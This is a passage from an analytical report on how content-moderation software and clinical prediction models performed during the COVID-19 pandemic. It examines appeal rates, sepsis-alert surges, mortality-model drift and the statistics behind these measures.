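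The jump in successful appeals doesn't show whether errors became more common. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them by mistake. Ten of the wronged uploaders appeal and win, while 30 rule-breakers appeal and lose, so 25% of appeals succeed. The platform then stops issuing strikes, which gives rule-breakers less reason to appeal. Only ten of them do, while ten wronged uploaders still appeal and win, so the success rate rises to 50% even though the software makes as many mistakes as before.

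In that example, though, reinstated videos stay at 1% of removals, whereas at YouTube their share doubled. Either a larger share of removals were wrong, or uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed had become more likely to appeal. YouTube was withholding strikes, which gave those uploaders less reason to appeal, so a higher error rate is the more likely explanation. It also fits YouTube's account of its choice.

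Removals and reinstatements can't be matched exactly by quarter, because uploaders have 30 days to appeal and, as Google's *Transparency Report* notes, a reinstatement may relate to a removal in an earlier quarter. Comparisons with 2019 are even less reliable. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) gave 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements for the last quarter of that year, but Google later revised its data to exclude appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, and to correct the reinstatement figures.

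A platform can estimate its error rate directly by checking a random sample of removals, including those that users would never have appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how staff label sampled posts as violating or not, sometimes with two people reviewing each post and a third settling disagreements. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of removals that were correct. If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 100 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 8% and 12%.

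### Where removals fell

Facebook and its photo-sharing service Instagram had the same shortage of reviewers, but the effect varied by subject. The table gives the number of posts the company acted on. The hate-speech figures come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Instagram's second-quarter figure for child exploitation comes from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). The other figures come from Gizmodo (2020).

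| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | About 481,000 |

Rosen, the Facebook vice president responsible for this work, attributed the rise in hate-speech removals to better detection software and its extension to more languages. He said in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that the company relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, but that reviewers could not easily look at such graphic material at home with others around them. The company therefore used AI to rank posts by severity so that the remaining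 reviewers saw the worst first, and began bringing a small number of people back to the office.

Losing one reviewer could also prevent many removals. After a person judges an image, software can find and remove identical or nearly identical copies. If nobody judges the first image, the copies may stay up too.

The shortage of reviewers doesn't explain all of the decline, however. Facebook had acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, so the largest fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. Instagram's figures are stronger evidence that the shortage reduced removals. In the third quarter, its suicide and self-injury removals rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million and its child-exploitation removals returned to 1 million, as Facebook reported in November. Reviewers were returning by then, although the company was also improving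 its software. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records later changes to some of Facebook's 2020 figures, including those for suicide and self-injury.

EFF, a digital-rights group, cited Instagram's drop in child-exploitation removals as an example of automated moderation's shortcomings. That is a reasonable reading of the Instagram figures, but Facebook's removals in the same category rose.

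A removal count can also fall because people post harmful material less often. Facebook normally checks for this, and for posts it has missed, by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. In the second quarter, the shortage of reviewers kept it from calculating prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity, and often from offering appeals. An appeals calculation like YouTube's would therefore be a poor measure of wrongful removals. Users could still register disagreement, and staff looked for patterns in those complaints and restored some posts.

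In the first half of 2020, Twitter (now X) acted against 34% fewer accounts for abuse than in the previous six months, 35% fewer for hateful conduct, 49% fewer for encouraging suicide or self-harm and 58% fewer for sharing nude images without consent. Twitter had increased its use of automation, but it blamed the declines on disruption to its reviewers' work. Action against child sexual exploitation, where Twitter had expanded its teams, rose by 68%.

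Twitter's half-yearly figures don't show when enforcement changed. If enforcement on self-harm was normal until mid-March, the 49% drop over the first half of 2020 implies a fall of about 84% after that. Time (2021) reported that action for hateful conduct rose by 77% in the second half of the year, which would put it about 15% above its level in late 2019. But Twitter had widened its hate-speech rules in the meantime, so the return of staff can't explain the whole increase.

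While both companies were short of reviewers, removals reached a record high at YouTube and fell sharply at Twitter. The number of removals depended largely on whether a company let its software act when no reviewer was available, so a rise or fall is weak evidence of the software's accuracy.

### Reviewers return to YouTube

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. According to Tubefilter, he explained that machines could not be as precise as people, and that reviewers made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

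Mohan also defended the software's speed. He said that more than half of the 11 million removed videos had no views and more than 80% had fewer than ten, according to MyJoyOnline. The 80% figure conflicts with the same outlet's earlier report that three-quarters had ten views or fewer. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, between 64.7% and 80.5% of removed videos had no views in every quarter from late 2017 to late 2019. Unless Mohan's "over 50 percent" was a considerable understatement, a larger share of removed videos had been watched than before.

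Early removal protects viewers from harmful videos. But removing a harmless video can hurt the uploader even if few people have seen it, since the uploader may have been about to share it with friends or customers. Low view counts may also help explain why so few people appealed, since someone with no audience yet has less reason to contest the removal of one video.

### Automation in 2025 and 2026

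Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026) reports that YouTube removed 11.15 million videos from April to June 2026, close to the total for the same months of 2020. Software was first to detect about 99% of them, up from 95% in the 2020 period. Human reviewers still handle videos that require more context, and YouTube uses their decisions to refine its models.

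A smaller share of appeals now succeeds. In March 2025, Google's appeals page showed 9,456,987 video removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements for one quarter. This means 15% of appeals succeeded and 0.8% of removed videos were reinstated, the latter close to the level of early 2020. But 5% of removals were now appealed, so the people appealing may differ from those who appealed in 2020.

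Meta publishes a more direct measure, precision. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first estimates, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was still a mistake. These averages can hide short failures. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

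Meta is now deliberately replacing human reviewers with AI. Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* reports that in March 2026 Meta announced it would rely less on outside moderation firms as more advanced AI proved consistently better than its current methods. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had already taken over about half of human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times.

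Meta says these models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But some of its employees told the Guardian that the systems often misread context, particularly outside English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that Meta's percentages come from internal tests, and that Meta has not made public what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Both sides could be right, since a model can do better than human reviewers on average but worse in a particular language. It can also make fewer mistakes per decision but more in total if it makes many more decisions.

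Human labels remain a weak point, as they were in 2020. Meta trained the new models on reviewers' past decisions, which can become outdated as slang, scams and the rules change. The company says human experts will continue to train and evaluate the models. But it is also starting to use AI to measure the prevalence of harmful posts, and if that model misses the same posts as the model that removes them, the published figure will be too low.

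## Deployed health models followed through the pandemic

YouTube never learned whether most of its removals in the spring of 2020 were correct, because few uploaders appealed. Hospitals can check their software more easily, because the records that contain a model's predictions usually also show whether the patient developed the illness. Several research teams used such records to follow medical models through the pandemic. One well-known study, however, counted a model's alerts without checking whether they were right.

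### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening consequence of infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with the Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospitals set the alert threshold at 6, and many others use 5 or 6.

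In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how far alerts had risen there and elsewhere, using the model's scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The study applied a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

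| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the people who would have come in for them were less likely to set off an alert. If daily alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen to 14%. By this estimate, the fall in patient numbers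 accounts for about 5 points of the 11-point increase, and additional alerts account for about 6.

In the first week after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts than before, and the share of patients with alerts rose only because the wards were emptying. Between the second and third weeks, alerts rose by 31% while the number of patients hardly changed. The model had produced one alert a day for every 11 patients before the pandemic, and by the third week it was producing one for every five.

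Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their alert counts fit two explanations. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted Michigan's experience as the first, dataset shift. If the model was responding to fever and low oxygen levels caused by COVID-19 rather than by bacterial sepsis, many of the extra alerts were false.

The other explanation is that the remaining patients were sicker, so more of them needed attention. In a first-wave evaluation of a separate Epic model, the Deterioration Index, more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients died or had to move to intensive care. Alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals but followed no consistent pattern at smaller ones. This could be because the most seriously ill patients went to large hospitals, or because those hospitals had more COVID-19 patients who could set off false alerts.

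Nurses' complaints can't settle the matter either, because false alarms can increase even when the model is no less accurate. If one alert in ten were correct both before and during the pandemic, staff would have dealt with about 858 false alarms a day before it and 1,227 during it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check how many patients with alerts developed sepsis in each period, and how many patients with sepsis had no alert.

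A correct alert could also prompt the wrong response. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Those procedures typically include antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. A nurse might therefore reasonably find an alert unhelpful even when the patient was in danger.

The model had performed poorly before COVID-19. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), some of the same researchers tested it on about 38,000 Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. If someone had measured a low positive predictive value in April 2020, they would have needed this earlier figure to tell whether the pandemic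 had made the model worse.

Epic has since revised the model. STAT, a health news site, reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2020 alert counts are therefore weak evidence about the newer version.

Michigan paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission. The nurses had noticed the change long before anyone published a count, and the hospital had the authority and the technical means to switch the alerts off. Some accounts exaggerate how long the problem lasted. New America, for example, wrote that the overload came to light months into the pandemic and led Michigan to shut down its use of the algorithm.

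### A cancer model that missed more patients

Staff are less likely to notice when a model produces too few alerts. At the cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. It recalculates this risk on the Thursday before an appointment, using the patient's age, illnesses and laboratory results over the previous 180 days. Since January 2019, the health system has prompted clinicians to discuss with patients whose risk is above 10% what care they would want if they became seriously ill.

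The preprint *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the model's scores with recorded deaths, using data from 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020. From January 2019 to February 2020, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%.

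The true positive rate fell by 16.5 percentage points, or 28% of its earlier level. For every 100 patients who died, the model missed about 41 before the pandemic and about 58 in the later period. Two of the researchers rounded the 28% up in their essay for New America, writing that the model was "30 percent less likely" to identify a sick patient.

Those figures use each patient's first appointment in the period. When the researchers instead picked one of each patient's appointments at random, the true positive rate still fell, from 71.5% to 59.8%. This 11.7-point drop was smaller, but still well beyond what chance would explain. The random appointments probably gave higher rates because many came later in an illness, when the record showed more signs of decline.

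Overall mortality was similar in the two periods, so a change in the number of deaths can't explain the drop. The patients' ages, other illnesses and laboratory values were also similar. But the average predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0%, and the share of appointments above the 10% threshold fell from 35.0% to 28.2%.

The researchers suspect that missing laboratory tests lowered the scores. The share of appointments with no earlier tests on record rose from 17.7% before the pandemic to 24.1% in the later period. To check whether this rise was unusual, the team trained a second model on pre-pandemic data to predict which patients would have tests. It predicted tests for 81.2% of the later appointments, but only 75.9% had them.

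Patients with no recent tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5% in the later period, against 14.0% for those with tests. Before 2020, a lack of tests may have been a useful sign of good health, because doctors order more tests for people who seem ill. It became less reliable when ill people also stayed away from clinics and laboratories.

Judging by the published averages, a complete lack of tests seems to explain only part of the decline. If 17.7% of later appointments had lacked tests, as before the pandemic, and the average scores had still been 1.5% for untested patients and 14.0% for tested patients, the overall average would have been 11.8%. The actual average was 11.0%, so the increase in untested patients accounts for about 0.8 points of the 2.2-percentage-point drop. Patients who had some tests but fewer than usual may explain more of it, since this comparison counts them as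 tested.

Phone and video appointments increased from almost none to 26.4% of the total. Their average score was 10.3%, compared with 11.2% for in-person visits, so the increase could have lowered the overall average by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers also acknowledge that the patients may have differed in ways they could not measure, such as how far their cancers had spread.

A summary of the later journal article, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that the model's calibration and overall discrimination (its ability to rank patients, measured by AUROC) did not markedly decline. Because the clinics used a fixed threshold, the true positive rate can fall even if the ranking stays the same. If every patient's score drops by a fifth, the order doesn't change, but a patient who would have scored 12% now scores 9.6%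 and no longer triggers a prompt.

In that simple case, the clinics could fix the problem by lowering the threshold from 10% to 8%. At Pennsylvania, the scores probably did not all fall by the same proportion, since patients without tests were affected most. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed patients, but it would have done little for someone whose score had dropped to 1.5%. Average predicted risk also fell by a sixth while mortality stayed about the same, so the predictions must have become too low relative to the deaths, even if the researchers did not consider the change in calibration marked.

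The share of appointments above the threshold began to recover in June 2020, rising by about 0.8 percentage points a month, which the researchers attribute to patients returning to routine care. They did not report whether the true positive rate also recovered. They also did not measure how many clinicians raised the subject without a prompt, so the number of missed alerts does not show how many conversations were missed.

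### Rarer outcomes and a veterans' risk score

The Veterans Health Administration, the largest health system in the United States, gives primary care patients a Care Assessment Needs score, based on a model that predicts whether they will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It ranks veterans by predicted risk, and several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Whereas lower scores meant fewer alerts at Pennsylvania, the size of this high-risk group is fixed, so the model flags as many people in a year with few hospital stays as in a year with many.

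Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, analyzed 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. The model's developers had trained it on 2016 records, and the administration put it into use in January 2019. The researchers applied the original formula to every year from 2016 to 2020, scoring each veteran once each December and checking for hospital stays and deaths up to the following March.

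No measure of performance changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Over the full period, however, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This is a drop of 4 percentage points (given as "4%" in the study's abstract), or more than a fifth of the starting level. The true positive rate hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which the researchers calculate as 18,288 more false positives among about 5.5 million veterans.

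This pattern is what one would expect if the outcome had simply become rarer. The size of the effect follows from a formula:

positive predictive value = true positive rate × prevalence ÷ share of people flagged

The fall in prevalence is enough by itself to explain nearly all of the decline in positive predictive value. In the 2016 data, 3.76% of veterans had the outcome and the model correctly flagged 1.82% of all veterans, which gives a true positive rate of 48.4%. The model flagged 10% of veterans in total, so its positive predictive value was 18.2%. If prevalence drops to the 2.97% recorded for the 2020 scores, while the true positive rate and the share flagged stay the same, positive predictive value becomes 0.484 × 2.97% ÷ 10%, or about 14.4%.

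The table shows this calculation for each year. The first column of figures comes from the study, and the others are calculated from its published percentages, so they differ slightly from the study's own results.

| Scores from December | Veterans who had the outcome | True positive rate | Positive predictive value | Positive predictive value if the true positive rate had stayed at 48.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
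| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.2% | 14.4% |

The pandemic does not easily explain the largest drop in positive predictive value, which occurred between the 2018 and 2019 scores and made up about two-thirds of the decline. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended around 30 March 2020, so only about 18 of them came after the US government declared a national emergency. Over the full 90 days, the outcome was 20% less common than in the same months a year earlier. For those 18 days alone to cause that drop, there would have to have been almost no hospital stays or deaths during them among more than five million veterans.

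Something else probably contributed. Kolla and colleagues list better data and new diagnostic criteria among general reasons an outcome's recorded frequency can change, but they do not identify a cause for this drop. Their comparison of periods also makes the drop easy to miss. The pre-pandemic period ends with the 2018 scores and the pandemic period starts with the 2019 scores, so neither includes the change between those years. Within the pandemic period, positive predictive value fell by only 1.4 percentage points, from 15.7% to 14.3%.

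The researchers also found marked shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, mostly between the 2019 and 2020 scores. Several recorded how much care a veteran had used, such as office visits, telephone consultations and days in hospital. Others were measurements that depend on such visits, including blood pressure and albumin, a protein in the blood.

The researchers retrained the model on the 2016 records without the shifted inputs, but its performance drifted just as much on every measure. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the model flags 10% of veterans, including about half of those who will have the outcome, its positive predictive value must fall when the outcome becomes rarer, whichever inputs it uses. To keep that value unchanged, the model would have had to flag about 61% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome.

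Recalibration would not have helped with this problem either, because the same veterans would still have made up the top 10%. It could only have corrected the predicted probabilities, which were too high. The 2020 predictions averaged 3.7%, while 3.0% of veterans had the outcome. The model's AUROC was stable, so an audit that checked only AUROC would have missed the poor calibration and the growing number of false positives.

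Some of those false positives may have been veterans who really were at high risk. A veteran who needed hospital treatment in January 2021 but stayed at home for fear of infection counts as a false positive if he survived the 90 days, even if the model was right about how ill he was. The model had also been in use since 2019, so extra care for people in the high-risk group could have kept some of them out of hospital and made correct predictions look wrong. The study can't separate these cases from veterans who were simply well.

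The larger number of false positives affected a measure that several offices at the administration track, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. In the researchers' adapted version of this measure, the share was 2.89% in 2018, 2.61% in 2019 and 2.76% in 2020. Among the veterans who received a visit, the proportion of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit fell slightly between 2018 and 2020, and the study's percentages suggest that the makeup of the group had changed, not that care had become harder to get. Among high-risk veterans who were hospitalized or died, about 6.1% received a visit in 2018 and 6.0% in 2020. Among the other high-risk veterans, the figure was about 2.2% in both years. The overall share fell because this second group, which was less likely to receive visits, made up more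 of the high-risk population in 2020.

Parikh, who also worked on this study, told the HMP Global Learning Network that the drift "undermines the algorithm's purpose". He added that palliative care can benefit patients who are not close to death, so a visit to a patient wrongly flagged as high-risk isn't necessarily wasted. The drift is a more direct problem for managers who compare hospitals or years on the assumption that "high-risk" always describes the same kind of patient.

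The study's data end in March 2021, and Kolla and colleagues suggest following such models after health care returns to normal. If hospital stays became as common as they were in 2018, the formula above implies that positive predictive value would return to between 18% and 19% without any change to the model. It would not return to that range if the early drop came from a lasting change in how the administration recorded its data.

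### Two models that stayed stable

Michigan, where nurses had complained about sepsis alerts, also had a model whose performance declined little in 2020. It predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals and can cause severe diarrhoea. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the model from July 2020 to June 2021. The model, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017, scored patients every day, but clinicians did not see the results.

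In a month-by-month comparison, AUROC was generally slightly higher during the pandemic months of 2020 than in 2019. April was an exception, but it had too few infections for a reliable estimate. Ötles and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have made the task easier. Gloves, gowns and other precautions probably reduced the spread of the bacterium between patients, so a larger share of the remaining infections would have been in people who already carried it when they arrived. To predict those cases, a model has to recognise who is vulnerable but doesn't have to predict who will be exposed in the hospital. The researchers did not test this explanation.

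The live run did slightly worse than a test on stored data from the previous year, with an AUROC of 0.767 instead of 0.778. To find out why, the team went back to the hospital's research database after the run and extracted the records for the same 26,864 hospital stays. With these tidier data, the model reached 0.783. The difference between the two years therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

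The −0.005 is a small improvement due to the passage of time, including changes in patients and care. The 0.016 is the decline caused by using live data. Doctors cancel or change medication orders, for example, so a live record can differ from the final one. The live system also failed to run on 10 days. Both effects are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how a hospital could blame the pandemic for an error that came from its own data feed.

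The earlier year ran to June 2020 and included the first wave, so comparing the two years does not cleanly isolate the pandemic's effect. In the year from July 2018, before the pandemic, AUROC was 0.794, higher than in either later year. That figure may be slightly inflated because the developers had used some 2018 data when choosing which inputs to keep.

The model did less well on other measures than on ranking patients. Its positive predictive value fell from 3.6% in the stored-data test to 2.6% in the live run. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better), worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and most of that change remained when the researchers used the tidier data. Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's predictions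 were therefore useful for ranking patients in both years, but not as literal probabilities.

A model in Amsterdam also remained stable, although its test began after the initial disruption. It predicts whether a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so doctors could skip the culture for patients at low risk. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran it in the background on 3,035 emergency visits from October 2021 to September 2022 (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*). Nearly 11% of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data.

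The average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests, although the patients and their results had clearly changed in some ways. The share of positive cultures was 13.4%, compared with 11.5% in the training data, and contaminated samples had also become more common. The proportion of patients admitted to hospital fell during the year as the hospital relaxed its COVID-19 rules.

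Both models may have stayed stable because they had plenty of recent information about each patient. The Michigan patients had been in hospital for at least three days. The Amsterdam patients were in an emergency department where staff were already drawing their blood, and the model ran only once it had at least a fifth of the required vital signs and a fifth of the laboratory results. By contrast, Pennsylvania's cancer patients could miss months of tests and still receive a score. None of the studies tested this explanation directly. The sepsis model was also used on inpatients, so regular measurements alone are unlikely to protect a model from a new disease.

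Schinkel and colleagues looked for drift using control charts, which show the average of the monthly results with a limit on either side, based on how much the results normally vary from month to month. A result outside the limits suggests a real change. None of the model's performance measures crossed these limits, and an updated analysis to February 2023 had the same result.

But the limits were wide, because each month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. With so few, chance alone would typically move the monthly AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, and the observed values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A sudden drop to 0.5, like the one at the airline, would have stood out, but a lasting fall from 0.78 to 0.73 could have gone unnoticed for months.

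## Tests of older models on pandemic data and masked faces

Researchers can study the pandemic's effect on a model without installing it in a hospital. They train the model on records from before March 2020, then test it unchanged on records from the pandemic and from an ordinary earlier period. They need the earlier period for comparison because models usually do somewhat worse on new data than on the data used to build them, even in normal times.

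Nobody sees the predictions in these tests, so nobody acts on them. This avoids a problem in the study of veterans, where extra care for high-risk patients could have made correct predictions look wrong. But the tests can't show how staff would have responded to a failing model, for example by pausing its alerts, as Michigan did for sepsis. Stored records are also tidier than a live data feed. Splitting the data by date doesn't separate the effects of the virus from those of cancelled operations, new hospital routines or changes in record-keeping.

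### Hospital admissions in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, analyzed 82,402 adult visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England, from April 2019 to April 2020. Their model predicts at triage, when staff sort patients by urgency, whether a patient will be admitted. It uses details such as age, past illnesses, main complaint, vital signs and whether the patient came by ambulance. The team trained it with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

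The researchers trained the model on 40,309 visits and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the lockdown and 4,726 from after it began. AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, more than chance would explain. The weekly results for March 2020 showed no clear decline, although the mix of patients had already begun to change. The researchers counted the weeks between the UK's first recorded COVID-19 death and the lockdown on 23 March as pre-pandemic, which may have made the overall drop look slightly smaller.

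The model scored better during the lockdown on another measure, average precision, because a larger share of patients needed admission. Average precision is a single-number summary of the precision-recall curve, which shows the positive predictive value (precision) and the true positive rate (recall) at every possible threshold.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need admission, and the model flags 75% of them and 20% of the others. Of its 365 flags, 225 (62%) are correct. During a lockdown, 400 of 1,000 patients need admission, and the model flags 75% of them and 25% of the others. Now 300 of its 450 flags (67%) are correct, even though the model has become worse at recognising patients who can go home. In Southampton, when the researchers likewise held the true positive rate at 75%, the decline appeared only as more false alarms among patients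 who were later discharged.

To see which inputs had changed in importance, the team calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of admission on average. For an 80-year-old who came by ambulance, it predicts 50% from the ambulance alone, 45% from age alone, and 70% from both. Adding the ambulance first raises the prediction by 20 points, and adding it after age raises it by 25, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 22.5 points. Age gets 17.5 points by the same method, and the two values add up to the 40-point difference from the average prediction. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added.

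The researchers ignored the sign of each value, converted the values to shares of each patient's total, and averaged the shares by week. Without the conversion, the higher admission rate would have made the inputs look more important overall.

The patient's means of arrival became more important to the model and stayed so, probably because people with minor injuries had stopped walking in. Breathing rate also became more important for a time. Staff were recording vital signs for more patients to assess COVID-19 risk. The main complaint became less important. The hospital's software had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult" and entered specific symptoms in another field, which the model came to rely on more. The hospital later added a COVID-19 category, but a model trained on older records would have treated it as missing information.

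SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, which may differ from how those inputs relate to the outcome. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if accuracy falls while the SHAP values stay the same, the cause is probably concept drift. In Southampton both accuracy and SHAP values changed, and they acknowledge that their method can't formally detect concept drift. They also propose tracking breathing rate as an early warning of outbreaks, since its importance to the model peaked in December 2019, around the flu season, and again in March 2020. Two peaks at one hospital are weak evidence that this would work, especially as more frequent recording may have contributed to the second.

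### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Average precision moved in the opposite direction at a Munich university hospital. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained an XGBoost model and a neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital after an operation. They trained both models on operations from June 2014 to March 2020 and tested them on four later periods. The table gives AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a measure much like average precision.

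| Period | Patients who died | XGBoost AUROC | XGBoost AUPR | Neural network AUROC | Neural network AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.8% | 0.951 | 0.144 | 0.942 | 0.187 |
| April–May 2020 | 1.0% | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 0.9% | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.160 |
| October 2020–May 2021 | 1.0% | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.958 | 0.193 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.8% | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.899 | 0.145 |

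The AUROC of the XGBoost models fell by 0.037 in the first wave, slightly more than in Southampton, although the researchers describe it as "almost unaffected". The first-wave estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.871 to 0.957), so the true AUROC may not have fallen at all. AUPR dropped by about half for XGBoost and by more for the neural network.

Prevalence explains the rise in Southampton, where many more patients needed admission, but not the fall in Munich. Deaths there became slightly more common, which would normally raise AUPR a little. The more direct cause of the fall was an increase in false alarms. At a threshold chosen from the training data, the XGBoost model's false positive rate rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. The model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died in the first wave and about 236 who survived, so 6.7% of the flagged patients died (the positive predictive value).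 If the false positive rate had stayed at 7.3%, the positive predictive value would have been over 9%.

The extra false alarms may have come from sicker patients who survived. The hospital had postponed planned operations, and emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases. Anaesthetists had graded some patients' general health on a five-point scale, and the share of these patients in grade 3 (severe illness) rose from 19.9% to 26.2%. A model that has learned to associate emergencies and poor health with death will give more patients high risk scores.

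With only 22 deaths, however, one patient can change AUPR a great deal. AUPR is roughly the average of the positive predictive values at the rank of each patient who died. For the highest-ranked death, that value is 100% if the patient is ranked first but 5% if the patient is ranked twentieth. Moving one death from first to twentieth place would therefore lower AUPR by at least 0.04, more than half of the fall for XGBoost, but would lower AUROC by only about 0.0004. The published confidence interval for the first-wave AUPR, 0.064 to 0.086, looks too narrow for so few deaths.

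The choice of baseline also matters. In Southampton the ordinary test period came after the training period, while the Munich researchers set aside a random part of the 2014–2020 records, so their baseline didn't include any decline due to the model's age. But ageing alone would not explain why the XGBoost model's AUROC recovered to 0.944 a few months later without retraining.

Record-keeping also changed. The share of patients with no health grade on file fell from 29.2% before the pandemic to 19.5% in the first wave and 15.1% by late 2021. This could have affected the predictions, because the researchers gave the models information about which values were missing. Andonov and colleagues think anaesthetists began to take the grade more seriously when the pandemic started. But the 29.2% is an average over almost six years, so records may already have been improving before then.

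### Yearly results from two other German hospitals

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested their own models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. Some of the researchers worked for the health-software company Dedalus. The team trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on records up to 2017 or 2018, then reported results by calendar year up to 2021. Annual figures can hide a decline that lasts two months.

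AUROC did not change significantly between any two years. But the 2020 figures average a bad April with quieter months, including January and February, before these hospitals had many COVID-19 patients. The researchers also scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, when the record was most complete. The results are therefore good evidence against a lasting decline in performance but weak evidence about the first wave.

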